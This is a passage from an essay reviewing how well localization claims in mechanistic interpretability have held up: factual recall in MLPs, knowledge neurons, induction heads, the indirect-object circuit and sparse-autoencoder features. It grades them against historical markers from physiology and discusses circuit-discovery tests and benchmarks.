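Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, examined that inference for a different behaviour, truthful answering. Following an earlier study, they chose the 16 attention heads, out of 1,024 in the chatbot Alpaca-7B, whose activations best separated true answers from false ones. A simple edit at these heads made the model more truthful, while the same kind of edit at 16 random heads had much less effect, which initially seemed to support the localization.

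But the simple edit used the same activation statistics that had picked out the heads, so it was bound to work well on them. Wang and Veitch then used training to find the best edit for each set of heads. With these edits, the random sets often did as well as the chosen one, and both came close to matching the results of training the whole model to be truthful. They also tried 24 single heads picked at random, and for five of these, editing that head alone was enough.

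Truthfulness is a general tendency, and it may be easier to change with edits anywhere in the network than a particular fact about the Space Needle. The experiment also used only one model. But it shows that an editing experiment needs an equally good edit elsewhere in the network as a control.

### Facts in newer models

Although editing proved to be poor evidence, tracing has given fairly consistent results. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) repeats it on Gemma-2-2B and finds that the MLPs matter most in layers 3 to 10. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) compares four models, including some that fill in masked words over several passes instead of writing from left to right. All four have an early site at the subject's last token, mainly in the MLPs. In models that take spoken questions, *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) also finds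 a strong effect in the middle MLPs, but part of the retrieval happens in the component that processes the sound.

Alibaba's Qwen models may be an exception. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho and colleagues, 2025) traced facts in 17 models. GPT and Llama models matched the earlier findings, but in Qwen models early attention mattered more than the MLPs. The same was true of DeepSeek models, though one of the main examples was a Qwen model that DeepSeek had trained further, so it is hardly a separate case.

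Choe and colleagues' methods also gave partly conflicting results. Restoring early attention in Qwen had a large effect, but holding it in its corrupted state made little difference. They concluded that the second method failed to suppress attention properly, and results from a third method, which blocks the outputs directly, supported this conclusion. The study of diffusion models also tested Qwen and found that early attention contributed, but only secondarily. The studies still disagree about how much attention contributes.

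Tracing becomes less reliable when it is used to identify a single layer. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) asks one model for the location of the Eiffel Tower in three wordings, and the peak moves from layer 16 to 12 to 20. This is only a handful of examples, but where a fact is stored should not depend on how the question is worded. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) shows why a single layer may be the wrong unit. In the diffusion model LLaDA-8B, no MLP layer has an effect above about 0.03 by itself. The MLPs of layers 1 to 8 together recover 0.781 of the effect, and adding the attention of the first layer raises this to 0.943.

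In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) looked for the smallest set of layers that can retrieve a fact. With the prompt "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", they let only some layers process Merkel at the position of her name and gave the other layers the activations for Bill Gates. If the model still answers "German", it doesn't need those other layers to process Merkel there to retrieve the fact.

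On 2,000 prompts per model, a fact needed about six steps in Llama 3.1 8B and eight in Qwen3 8B, counting the model's initial representation of the name. A third of the routes in Llama and more than three quarters in Qwen skipped at least one layer. About four fifths of cases also had a second, longer route that ended deeper in the network. Hochman and colleagues point out that a model may never use these second routes unless someone interferes with the model.

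They also suggest an explanation for Hase and colleagues' result. If retrieving a fact takes several necessary steps, an edit can succeed at any of them, wherever the fact is stored. Similarly, an experimenter could stop the pathway of enzymes A, B and C at any step.

### A neuron for Obama

Some recent evidence suggests that facts are not always spread out. Neuroscientists have long debated whether the brain has "grandmother cells", neurons that each respond to one particular person. In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) searched seven language models for similar MLP neurons. For each of 200 well-known people and places, they looked for the neuron that responded most strongly and consistently to the name across different prompts. In Qwen2.5-7B, 99 percent of these neurons were in the first six layers.

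They then multiplied each neuron's activation by a negative number. With a factor of −3, changing the Barack Obama neuron lowered the model's score on questions about him from 1.0 to 0.123, while its score on questions about Donald Trump stayed at 0.996. Of the 200 neurons, 131 had this kind of selective effect. Because reversing a signal is a stronger intervention than removing it, the test shows more clearly that changing the neuron can disrupt recall than that recall depends on it.

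A kind of rescue experiment gave better evidence. Yona and colleagues replaced the name in a question with X, as in "Who is the spouse of X?", set X's activations to the average for many names, and switched on the neuron for one person or place. They used 109 questions that the model could answer when the name was included. The right answer was among the model's top five predictions 63.3 percent of the time, compared with 1.8 percent when they switched on the neuron for a different person or place. This control partly answers Wang and Veitch, although Yona and colleagues did not search for the best possible edit at the wrong neuron. They also chose the signal strength separately for each name, which probably inflates the result.

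The same neuron responded to most misspellings of Obama's name, and the neuron for Paris responded to the city's name in other languages. The causal effects were weaker and less consistent in the other six models.

Yona's neurons and Hochman's long routes need not conflict, because the two studies describe different functions. Recognizing that a prompt is about Obama happens early, but retrieving his wife's name may still take several more layers, so a neuron can start the process without containing her name.

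### Induction heads

If an article has mentioned Oskar Minkowski and the word "Oskar" comes up again, "Minkowski" is a good guess for the next word. An induction head makes this guess by finding an earlier occurrence of the current token and copying the token that followed it. It depends on a head in an earlier layer, which marks each token with the one before it. The induction head attends to a token whose mark matches the current token.

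To measure this, researchers give a model 50 random tokens and then the same 50 again. The score is the share of a head's attention at each repeated token that goes to the token that followed it the first time. The tokens are random so that the model can't predict them from anything it learned in training.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) defines induction heads by their copying, so it is true by definition that they copy. The claim that transformers in general contain such heads could have been false, but Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, found them in all 12 models they examined, with sizes from 70 million to 7 billion parameters.

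The 2022 paper also makes a much broader claim, that induction heads play a major part in in-context learning. This is a model's ability to use what is in the prompt without changing its weights. In small models, the heads appeared during training at the same time as this ability improved, and removing them impaired it. But the paper measured the ability by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th, whereas most people now use "in-context learning" to mean doing a new task after seeing a few examples of it.

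A prompt for such a few-shot task might be "hot: cold, tall: short, early:". Copying can't produce "late", because that word isn't in the prompt. Other researchers had found heads whose output seems to encode the task, here "give the opposite". They called this output a function vector. To find such heads, they shuffled the answers in the prompt so that the examples no longer made sense, replaced one head's output with its average output on unshuffled prompts, and measured how much more likely the correct answer became.

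Yin and Steinhardt compared induction heads with function-vector heads in 12 models. In seven models, the top 2 percent of each kind shared no heads, and in the other five the overlap was 5 to 15 percent. Heads' induction and function-vector scores were still correlated, so removing the best induction heads could also remove heads that were fairly good at carrying function vectors.

They therefore ran the ablations twice on 19 few-shot tasks. When they ignored the overlap, removing induction heads did some harm and removing function-vector heads did more. When they removed induction heads but spared the top function-vector heads, models with more than a billion parameters did about as well as they did after losing random heads. Removing function-vector heads while sparing the top induction heads still did a lot of damage.

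The older measure gave the opposite result. In models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads hurt the prediction of later tokens more than removing function-vector heads did, though the difference shrank as models grew. In models with fewer than 160 million parameters, neither removal had much effect. The 2022 and 2025 papers disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because they localized different functions but called them by the same name.

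The ablations also don't show what happens during training. In the Pythia models, whose developers published intermediate versions, induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Few-shot accuracy began to rise when the induction heads appeared. Many function-vector heads had begun as induction heads, but no function-vector head turned into an induction head.

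Yin and Steinhardt suggest that induction heads, the simpler mechanism, help the model learn the more complex one. If so, ablating them after training would miss their contribution, just as lesions made only after training would have missed the motor cortex's contribution in Kawai's rats. Testing this would require removing induction heads while a model is still learning.

### The indirect-object circuit

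The sentence "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" should continue with "Mary". *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) describes a circuit of attention heads that GPT-2 small uses to find this name. Some heads detect that "John" occurs twice. Others, called S-inhibition heads, use this information to steer later heads away from "John". The last group, the name movers, attends to the remaining name and copies it to the output.

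The circuit is also the best-known case of backup in a network. When the researchers removed the three main name movers, the logit difference between "Mary" and "John" fell by only 5 percent. Other heads had changed their output, and four of them behaved much like name movers.

Some of this apparent repair may have a simpler cause. The circuit includes negative heads, which lower the logit of the name that the name movers promote. Suppose the name movers add 4 to the logit difference and a negative head subtracts half of that, or 2. Removing the name movers loses the 4 but also removes the −2, so the total falls by only 2 even though no other head has started copying the name. In the original experiment, the negative heads did subtract less after the ablation, and one began to increase the logit difference. This can't explain all of the repair, because other heads did start to copy the name.

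Changing the signal by degrees, as Kacser and Burns did with enzymes, helps separate these possibilities. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (October 2026) sets up such a test on this circuit by mixing the output of two name movers with their output on a partner prompt. A dose *k* multiplies their signal by 1 − 2*k*, so a dose of one half cancels the signal, a dose of 1 reverses it, and a dose of 4 reverses it and makes it seven times as strong. Ten of the circuit's heads are in later layers and can respond to the change, while ten in earlier layers cannot and so provide a useful comparison.

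How well the circuit explains the whole task is harder to judge. Faithfulness scores depend on the kind of ablation, as Zhang and colleagues found when they re-tested a well-known circuit in GPT-2 small. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) also finds that the model gets only 79.7 percent of the prompts right. A high average score over many prompts can still leave the model's failures on the other fifth unexplained.

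The circuit has also turned out to be less specialized than its name suggests. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) reproduces it in the larger GPT-2 Medium and compares it with the circuit for a different task, naming the colour of one object from a list. Part of the indirect-object circuit proved to be a general procedure for copying one item from a list of candidates. The circuit's location held up, but the description of its function changed because the original researchers had named it after the task they happened to test.

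This makes the circuit more interesting, because a mechanism that served only sentences about John and Mary would explain very little of what a language model does. But GPT-2 Medium is a small model from 2019, and success there does not show that current models solve the task the same way.

### Features from sparse autoencoders

Researchers arrived at the three claims so far by starting with a behaviour and looking for the parts responsible. Those who use sparse autoencoders start with the activations, look for parts in them, and then try to work out what each one does. Some hoped these parts, called features, would be the ones the model really uses. If so, training the autoencoder again should give the same features.

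*Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) reports that training was robust to a change of random seed, the number that sets the autoencoder's starting values and the order of its data. But two autoencoders can rebuild activations equally well without sharing a single feature. Paulo and Belrose found an overlap of only 30 percent in one model and similar disagreement in two others. An older type of autoencoder that penalizes large activations was more consistent than a newer one that keeps only the strongest few.

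Suppose a model stores some property as a point in a plane. One autoencoder represents the plane with a horizontal and a vertical direction, and another uses two diagonal ones.

| Point | Horizontal and vertical | Diagonal | Sums of the entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | 3 and 1 | 2.83 and 1.41 | 4 and 4.24 |
| (2, 2) | 2 and 2 | 2.83 and 0 | 4 and 2.83 |
| (3, 0) | 3 and 0 | 2.12 and 2.12 | 3 and 4.24 |

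Both descriptions rebuild every point exactly. The training penalty favours the one with the smaller sum, which depends on which points are common. If the points are spread evenly, neither has an advantage, and the choice between them is random. Comparing the autoencoders feature by feature would show no match, since each diagonal is 45 degrees from both of the other directions, even though the two planes are identical.

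Gerasimov and colleagues saw the same thing in an artificial data set with known features. In real models, they estimated how likely each feature was to reappear in similar form in another run. Features that seldom reappeared mostly responded to rare details of spelling or wording, and removing them made little difference to the model's predictions.

The 30 percent figure overstates the problem because it weights trivial and important features equally. The problem is still serious for anyone who claims that a model represents something in one particular feature of one autoencoder. They would need to train several autoencoders and check that the feature returns.

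A feature that reappears can still have odd boundaries. Larger autoencoders tend to split features, for example by replacing a single bridge feature with several for different kinds of bridge.

Absorption is more misleading. Suppose a model represents "begins with S" and "is the word *snake*" as two directions at right angles, each with strength 1. An autoencoder with one feature for each direction must activate both on "snake", and the penalty is proportional to their total strength, 2. A single "snake" feature pointing halfway between the two directions can replace both with a strength of √2, or about 1.41. Training therefore favours the combined feature, and the "begins with S" feature does not activate on "snake", though it activates on other words that begin with S.

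Someone who looked at the texts that activate this feature would see only words with S and think the label was right. To find the S words the feature misses, they would have to collect words with S independently and check whether it responds to all of them. Beadle and Tatum had a similar problem with the mutants that never reached their sample.

### Grading the network claims

Each of these claims can be made about a narrow operation or about a broader capacity. The grades are based on evidence up to October 2026, mostly from models with 8 billion parameters or fewer.

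| Claim | What later work did to it | Grade so far |
|---|---|---|
| MLPs in the early and middle layers help to recall facts at the subject's last token | Tracing finds this in several model families, but Qwen may rely more on early attention | Narrowed |
| The middle MLPs store a model's facts | Recall needs several layers, often with alternative routes, as well as attention | Absorbed into a larger mechanism |
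| A few neurons hold each fact | The method finds neurons for grammar too, and in a small test the same neurons recur across unrelated facts | Kept in name only |
| Transformers contain heads that copy repeated sequences | All 12 models in a later comparison have them | Intact |
| Induction heads play a major part in in-context learning | They help to predict later tokens in a long text, but hardly matter for few-shot tasks in larger models | Narrowed |
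| Name movers copy the remaining name to the output | Holds in two versions of GPT-2, with backup heads | Intact |
| The circuit they belong to is for indirect objects | Part of it is a general way of copying from a list | Narrowed |
| Sparse autoencoders find directions with a recognizable meaning | The useful ones tend to return in a new training run, and many others do not | Narrowed |
| A sparse autoencoder lists the features a model really uses | The list changes with the random seed and the size of the autoencoder | Did not survive |

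Grading the two network localizations "intact" is generous, because most of the evidence for both comes from the same few methods the original researchers used. The motor cortex and pancreas claims got that grade because they held up under methods that did not exist in the nineteenth century.

The grade for knowledge neurons is the most likely to change. Yona's neurons are also single MLP neurons that selectively affect what a model can recall. If they turn out to be as clear in other models as in Qwen2.5-7B, a narrower form of Dai's claim would be true, in which a single neuron identifies the subject of a fact and other parts of the network supply the rest.

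## Can the historical markers tell robust network localizations from fragile ones?

All eight markers from the comparison of historical claims have counterparts in network research, and most are easier to check there. Network researchers also need a ninth marker, because a circuit found on one set of prompts may not work on another.

### Translating the markers

Some of the historical markers apply to neural networks with little change. A researcher can define a narrow behaviour and a way to score it before looking for the part of the network that produces it, and can test that part with methods that have different weaknesses. The researcher can also intervene in both directions, first changing the part and observing the output, then changing the prompt and observing the part.

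Repeating an experiment in models of other sizes and families is the equivalent of replicating it across species. Retraining the same design from new random starting values is more like testing another animal of the same species. Running one network repeatedly on the same prompt is not replication, because its activations are the same each time.

Activation patching is the usual form of rescue. Moving the component itself would be closer to Berthold's grafts, but an attention head from one network would probably fail in another, even if both contain heads that do the same job. Each network learns its own directions in the residual stream, so the transplanted head would read from and write to the wrong ones. We would learn as little from that failure as from the failure of the sheep's pancreas that Watson-Williams put into a human patient.

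A circuit can work well in isolation and still be a mixture, as Rai, Geva and Yao show in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026). They studied two tasks in Llama-3.1-8B, adding numbers and recalling which object is in which box. The addition circuit had a faithfulness of −0.17 on the box task, and the box circuit had 0.12 on addition. When they mixed the two sets of prompts and searched for a single circuit, it scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes, at least as well as the separate circuits did on their own tasks. Someone who did not know the prompts came from two tasks might have given this circuit one name, much as Buchner called the active contents of yeast juice zymase.

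To test for a double dissociation, researchers ablate each of two tasks' circuits in turn and measure performance on both tasks. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, did this for six tasks in five models. When the circuits consisted of attention heads and whole MLPs, ablating a task's own circuit reduced accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating another task's circuit. With a second method of finding circuits, the gap was 5.4 points. In one Llama model, all six circuits shared 17 components, 14 of them MLPs. Ablating these components harms every task, so the harm to any one task doesn't show that they are specific to it.

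Circuits made of single neurons were far more specific, with gaps of 27 to 29 points. But only about 4 percent of the neurons that mattered for a typical prompt recurred in at least half of the task's prompts, compared with 78 to 89 percent for heads and MLPs. Li and Subramani's two search methods also agreed poorly. The two methods' circuits for the same task shared 23 percent of their combined components, while the first method's circuits for two different tasks shared 56 percent.

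Testing scope requires new kinds of prompts, because held-out prompts from the same template differ only in details such as names. Rai and colleagues wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the grammar, complexity or subject matter but not the task. In three models, they found a circuit for each variant and tested it on a related one. In 43 of 136 pairs, both circuits worked on the other variant. In 86 pairs only one did, and in 7 neither did. Both circuits worked in all 9 pairs for completing a repeated sequence, the job of induction heads, but in only 3 of 21 pairs for choosing the right name, as in the sentences about John and Mary.

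The circuit found for a behaviour can depend heavily on grammar alone. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) finds that GPT-2 small's circuits for subject-verb agreement overlap substantially between sentences of the same template, but hardly at all between two different templates. Williams and colleagues sensibly suggest studying a behaviour's edge cases and how it breaks down while looking for its mechanism. A researcher who did this might discover that the behaviour has more than one circuit before naming any of them.

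### Scoring the four claims

The next table scores the four network claims on roughly the evidence available when each was new. "Names" stands for the indirect-object circuit, and "features" stands for the claim that a sparse autoencoder lists the features a model really uses.

| Marker | Network test | Facts in middle MLPs, 2022 | Heads that copy, 2022 | Names, 2022 | Features, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
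| Narrow function, measured separately | Define and score the behaviour before choosing the part | Partly | Yes | Yes | No |
| Agreement between methods | Use methods with different weaknesses | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Interventions in both directions | Change the part, then change the prompt | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Rescue | Restore an activation in a corrupted run | Yes | No | Partly | No |
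| Activity of the isolated part | Run the part with the rest ablated | No | No | Yes | Partly |
| Double dissociation | Ablate two circuits and test both tasks | No | No | No | No |
| Replication across species | Use new seeds, sizes and model families | Partly | Yes | No | Partly |
| Scope | Use new kinds of prompts | Partly | Yes | No | Partly |
| Test for selection bias | Fix the sample of behaviours in advance | No | No | No | No |

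If a "yes" counts for two points and a "partly" for one, copying heads score 10, names 8, facts 7 and features 5. Their grades so far follow the same order, from "intact" for the copying heads to "did not survive" for the features.

The match is weak evidence for the markers. If the scores were random and had no ties, the two claims that held up best would get the top two scores one time in six. Hindsight is a problem here too, and changing one or two entries would give facts and names the same score.

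The separate rows are more useful than the totals, because the markers a claim lacks suggest where it will need revision. The name circuit had not been tested on new kinds of prompts, and later work narrowed its scope. Nobody had shown that the middle MLPs could recall a fact in isolation, and recall turned out to need other layers. A "yes" can also mislead, as it did when causal tracing rescued facts.

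### Behaviours that fit a template

Delbrück objected that Beadle and Tatum could study only the mutants that their medium kept alive. Circuit researchers face a similar limit. Activation patching works best when the prompt fits a short template, the answer is one token, and changing one detail of the prompt changes the answer. Completing "John gave a drink to" is an ideal case. Researchers seldom study behaviours that don't meet these conditions, such as deciding which of an essay's arguments to answer first, whether or not a small part of the network carries them out.

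*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) calls this "streetlight interpretability", after the man who looks for his keys under the streetlight because that is where he can see. It says that researchers deliberately chose tasks that are simple to define and study, and that attempts to study arbitrary circuits have gone less well.

An invented example shows how much the filter could inflate the apparent share of behaviours that can be localized. Suppose a model has 1,000 behaviours, and small circuits carry out 300 of them. If researchers can write a good template for 60 percent of those 300 but only 10 percent of the other 700, they will study 180 of the first group and 70 of the second. They will find circuits in 72 percent of the cases they study, although the true share is 30 percent. If they then publish mainly their successes, the share in the literature will be even higher.

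Horowitz and Leupold answered Delbrück with temperature-sensitive mutants, which survived at low temperatures whether or not the medium could replace the function they had lost. Researchers could do the equivalent for networks by choosing a sample of behaviours before they know whether any can be localized. For example, they might pick 200 random places in ordinary text where the model confidently predicts the next word. Before looking for any circuits, they would choose the search method, the largest circuit they would accept and the score it must reach. They would then report all 200 results, including failures.

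Atwood and Mukai's reply would apply here too, because the sample could also be selective. Some of the 200 predictions would have no natural partner prompt, and dropping them would bring back the original bias. Researchers could use mean ablation for those cases, since it needs no matched partner. But a sample of next words would still miss behaviours that take many words, such as keeping to a plan.

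Li and Subramani come closest to such a sample. Two of their six tasks are sets of exam-style questions from ARC, a benchmark designed to test reasoning, not to suit circuit research. For both sets, the circuits of heads and MLPs mattered for accuracy but were hardly specific to the task. Of the six tasks, only addition had components whose removal did much more harm to it (95 percent of accuracy lost) than to the other tasks (25 percent), so the lack of specificity is not confined to tasks that are hard to fit into a template. Six hand-picked tasks are too few to estimate how often localization works.

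### Statistical tests and benchmarks

In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) turned the idea of a perfect circuit into three strict tests:

- *Equivalence.* On a random prompt, the circuit and the full model should be about equally likely to outscore each other, within 10 percentage points of even odds.
- *Independence.* Once the circuit is gone, the remaining network's scores should be statistically unrelated to the full model's.
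- *Minimality.* Removing any connection in the circuit should matter more than removing one from a random path added to the circuit.

Shi and colleagues applied these tests to six published circuits. The two from networks compiled from known programs passed all three tests. The induction circuit passed independence and minimality, and a circuit that completes code documentation passed only minimality. The name circuit and a circuit that picks a year later than a given year failed all three. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20 percent of the name circuit's connections and half of the year circuit's with little loss.

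This ranking agrees with the table, since copying did best again. But the induction and documentation circuits came from toy transformers, which may simply be easier to analyze than GPT-2 small.

The strict tests also set a standard that the historical successes could not meet. The pancreas would fail the minimality test, because most of it makes digestive juice. The motor cortex would probably fail the independence test, because Fritsch and Hitzig's dogs could still move a leg after losing the cortical centre for it. The equivalence test counts how often the circuit or the model does better, regardless of the margin, so a circuit that is very slightly worse than the model on every prompt fails completely.

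Shi and colleagues therefore added easier tests that compare a circuit with random ones. The name circuit is far from perfect, but it was more faithful to the model than random circuits containing 90 percent of the model's connections, so its performance is not due to chance.

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025) is a benchmark that compares search methods on four tasks and five models. It has one contest for finding circuits and another for finding where a network represents a particular variable in a proposed algorithm. In the second, sparse-autoencoder features did no better than ordinary neurons, and a method that learns the right direction from labelled examples did best. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that entrants in a later competition with the same benchmark improved their circuits by combining several methods and filtering out components with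 unstable effects.

In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) repeated whole circuit searches on 100 random resamplings of the same prompts, and also varied the wording and the settings. The resulting circuits differed a great deal, partly because fast search methods only approximate each component's effect. But even the exact effects varied widely from prompt to prompt. More precise measurement would not remove that variation, so researchers should report how often each component appeared across the repeated searches, as well as the final circuit.

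### Several right answers

A search could find the same circuit every time even if other circuits work too. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied a network small enough that they could test every possible circuit. It had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. They found 85 circuits that gave the right answers on their own. On average, each circuit had about 536 consistent interpretations as a set of logic gates. They also started from two different algorithms for XOR and found 159 places in the network that matched one or the other perfectly.

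Many of the 85 circuits may be near copies, since adding an idle connection to a working circuit produces another working circuit. But this duplication does not explain how two different algorithms could both match. Patching experiments of this kind therefore cannot always determine which algorithm a network uses, even when every measurement is exact.

In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) used the name task to look for the same problem in GPT-2. After finding one circuit, they searched again with a penalty for reusing its connections. The first circuit had 1,158 connections and the second had 1,289, but they shared only 96. With everything else set to zero, each circuit produced the right name every time.

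When the researchers removed one circuit and kept the rest of the model, accuracy fell to about 46 percent, slightly worse than guessing, although more than nine tenths of the other circuit remained. So the circuits did not back each other up the way two kidneys do. Either the connections they share are important or the rest of the model interferes. The search also selected for circuits whose removal disrupts the task, which partly explains the result.

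Chen and colleagues conclude that several mechanisms coexist in the model's normal operation. But their search switched roughly 32,000 connections on or off until the model performed the task, so it may have assembled routes that the intact model never uses. Similarly, bacteria with extra copies of a gene can make serine by a route that is normally too slow to matter. The search still shows that a mechanism's good performance in isolation is not evidence that it is the only one.

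When several explanations fit equally well, researchers need other reasons to choose. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, collect such reasons from the philosophy of science. Besides accuracy, they value simplicity, success on data that nobody had when they proposed the explanation (which resembles Lakatos's test), and the ability to connect separate observations. They also want explanations that are hard to vary. An explanation meets this condition if no small change to it increases

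log(accuracy) − complexity

where accuracy is the probability that the explanation gives to the observed data.

Suppose an account of a circuit gives the data a probability of 1 in 1,024, so that encoding the data takes 10 bits. Adding "except in passive sentences" makes the account 6 bits longer. If the exception raises the probability to 1 in 128, the data takes 7 bits, and the 3 bits saved don't justify the 6 added. If it raises the probability to 1 in 2, it saves 9 bits, so it is worth adding, and the original account was too easy to improve. The same comparison can be used to judge revisions like the one that excluded Goltz's dog from claims about monkeys. It will not always favor a single account. Méloux and colleagues found that choosing the sparsest circuit did not narrow the candidates to one in their small networks.

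### How networks differ from animals

Networks are in some ways much easier to study than animals. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) point out in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that researchers can record every weight, activation and gradient (the signal that adjusts the weights) throughout training. They can therefore watch a part form, or go back to an earlier version of the network and remove the part before other parts come to depend on it. Ölveczky's group could train rats without a motor cortex, but could not return a trained rat's brain to its state before the rat learned the lever task.

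But there is less reason to expect separable parts in neural networks than in organisms. In Herbert Simon's parable, watchmakers need stable subassemblies because unfinished work falls apart whenever they are interrupted. Training adjusts all of a network's weights together, and no part has to work by itself before the rest exists. In the toy networks of *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. That median fell when the networks had to learn up to four logic gates at once. Language models are much larger and learn many more tasks, so we can't tell from these results which effect is stronger in them.

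A precise intervention can also mislead, because patching or steering may produce a combination of activations that no prompt would produce. The XOR study describes a dispute about "dormant pathways", which carry no relevant information in normal use but affect the output when an experimenter activates them. A researcher who activates one may wrongly conclude that the network normally uses it. Defenders of the method replied that its explanations still let people predict and control the network. That is a good answer for an engineer, but a localization claim is about what a part does without intervention.

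### Networks built for localization

Instead of hoping that training produces separate parts, designers could require them. Seet, Bozenhard and Osterman (2026), in *Enhancing AI Interpretability through Localised Architectures*, start from generalized additive models, in which each input has its own function and the output is their sum:

*y* = *β*₀ + *f*₁(*x*₁) + *f*₂(*x*₂) + …

Localization is trivial in an additive model, because only *f*₁ uses the first input. But an additive model cannot compute XOR. XOR requires the outputs for (0, 0) and (1, 1) to add up to 0 and those for (0, 1) and (1, 0) to add up to 2, whereas in an additive model both sums equal 2*β*₀ + *f*₁(0) + *f*₁(1) + *f*₂(0) + *f*₂(1). Adding terms that combine inputs lets the model compute XOR, but the more of these terms it has, the harder it is to attribute a result to any one input.

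Brain-Inspired Modular Training is less rigid. It gives the neurons of an ordinary network positions in space and penalizes long connections, which encourages neurons that work together to form clusters. According to Seet and colleagues, its developers reported more modular and interpretable networks with only slightly worse performance, but only on small tasks. Seet and colleagues want to go further and build hardware in which communication between units is limited and each unit can do more by itself. They expect such machines to be competitive on smaller datasets, which would not help anyone understand a large language model.

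Design choices such as the type of attention may matter too. *Architecture, Not Scale* (2026) compares three types of circuit in six language models. In the models with grouped-query attention, where several heads share keys and values, circuits were concentrated in one or two heads, stayed much the same across inputs and failed cleanly under ablation. Models of similar size with standard attention had more diffuse circuits that were harder to disable. These publicly available models also differ in other ways, so the comparison cannot establish that attention is the cause. Training two models that differ only in their attention would be a better test.

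Separate wiring also would not guarantee that each part has a job people can name. Watt's governor has only a few parts, all of them visible, but an engineer could still mistakenly look for one that compares the engine's speed with the desired speed.
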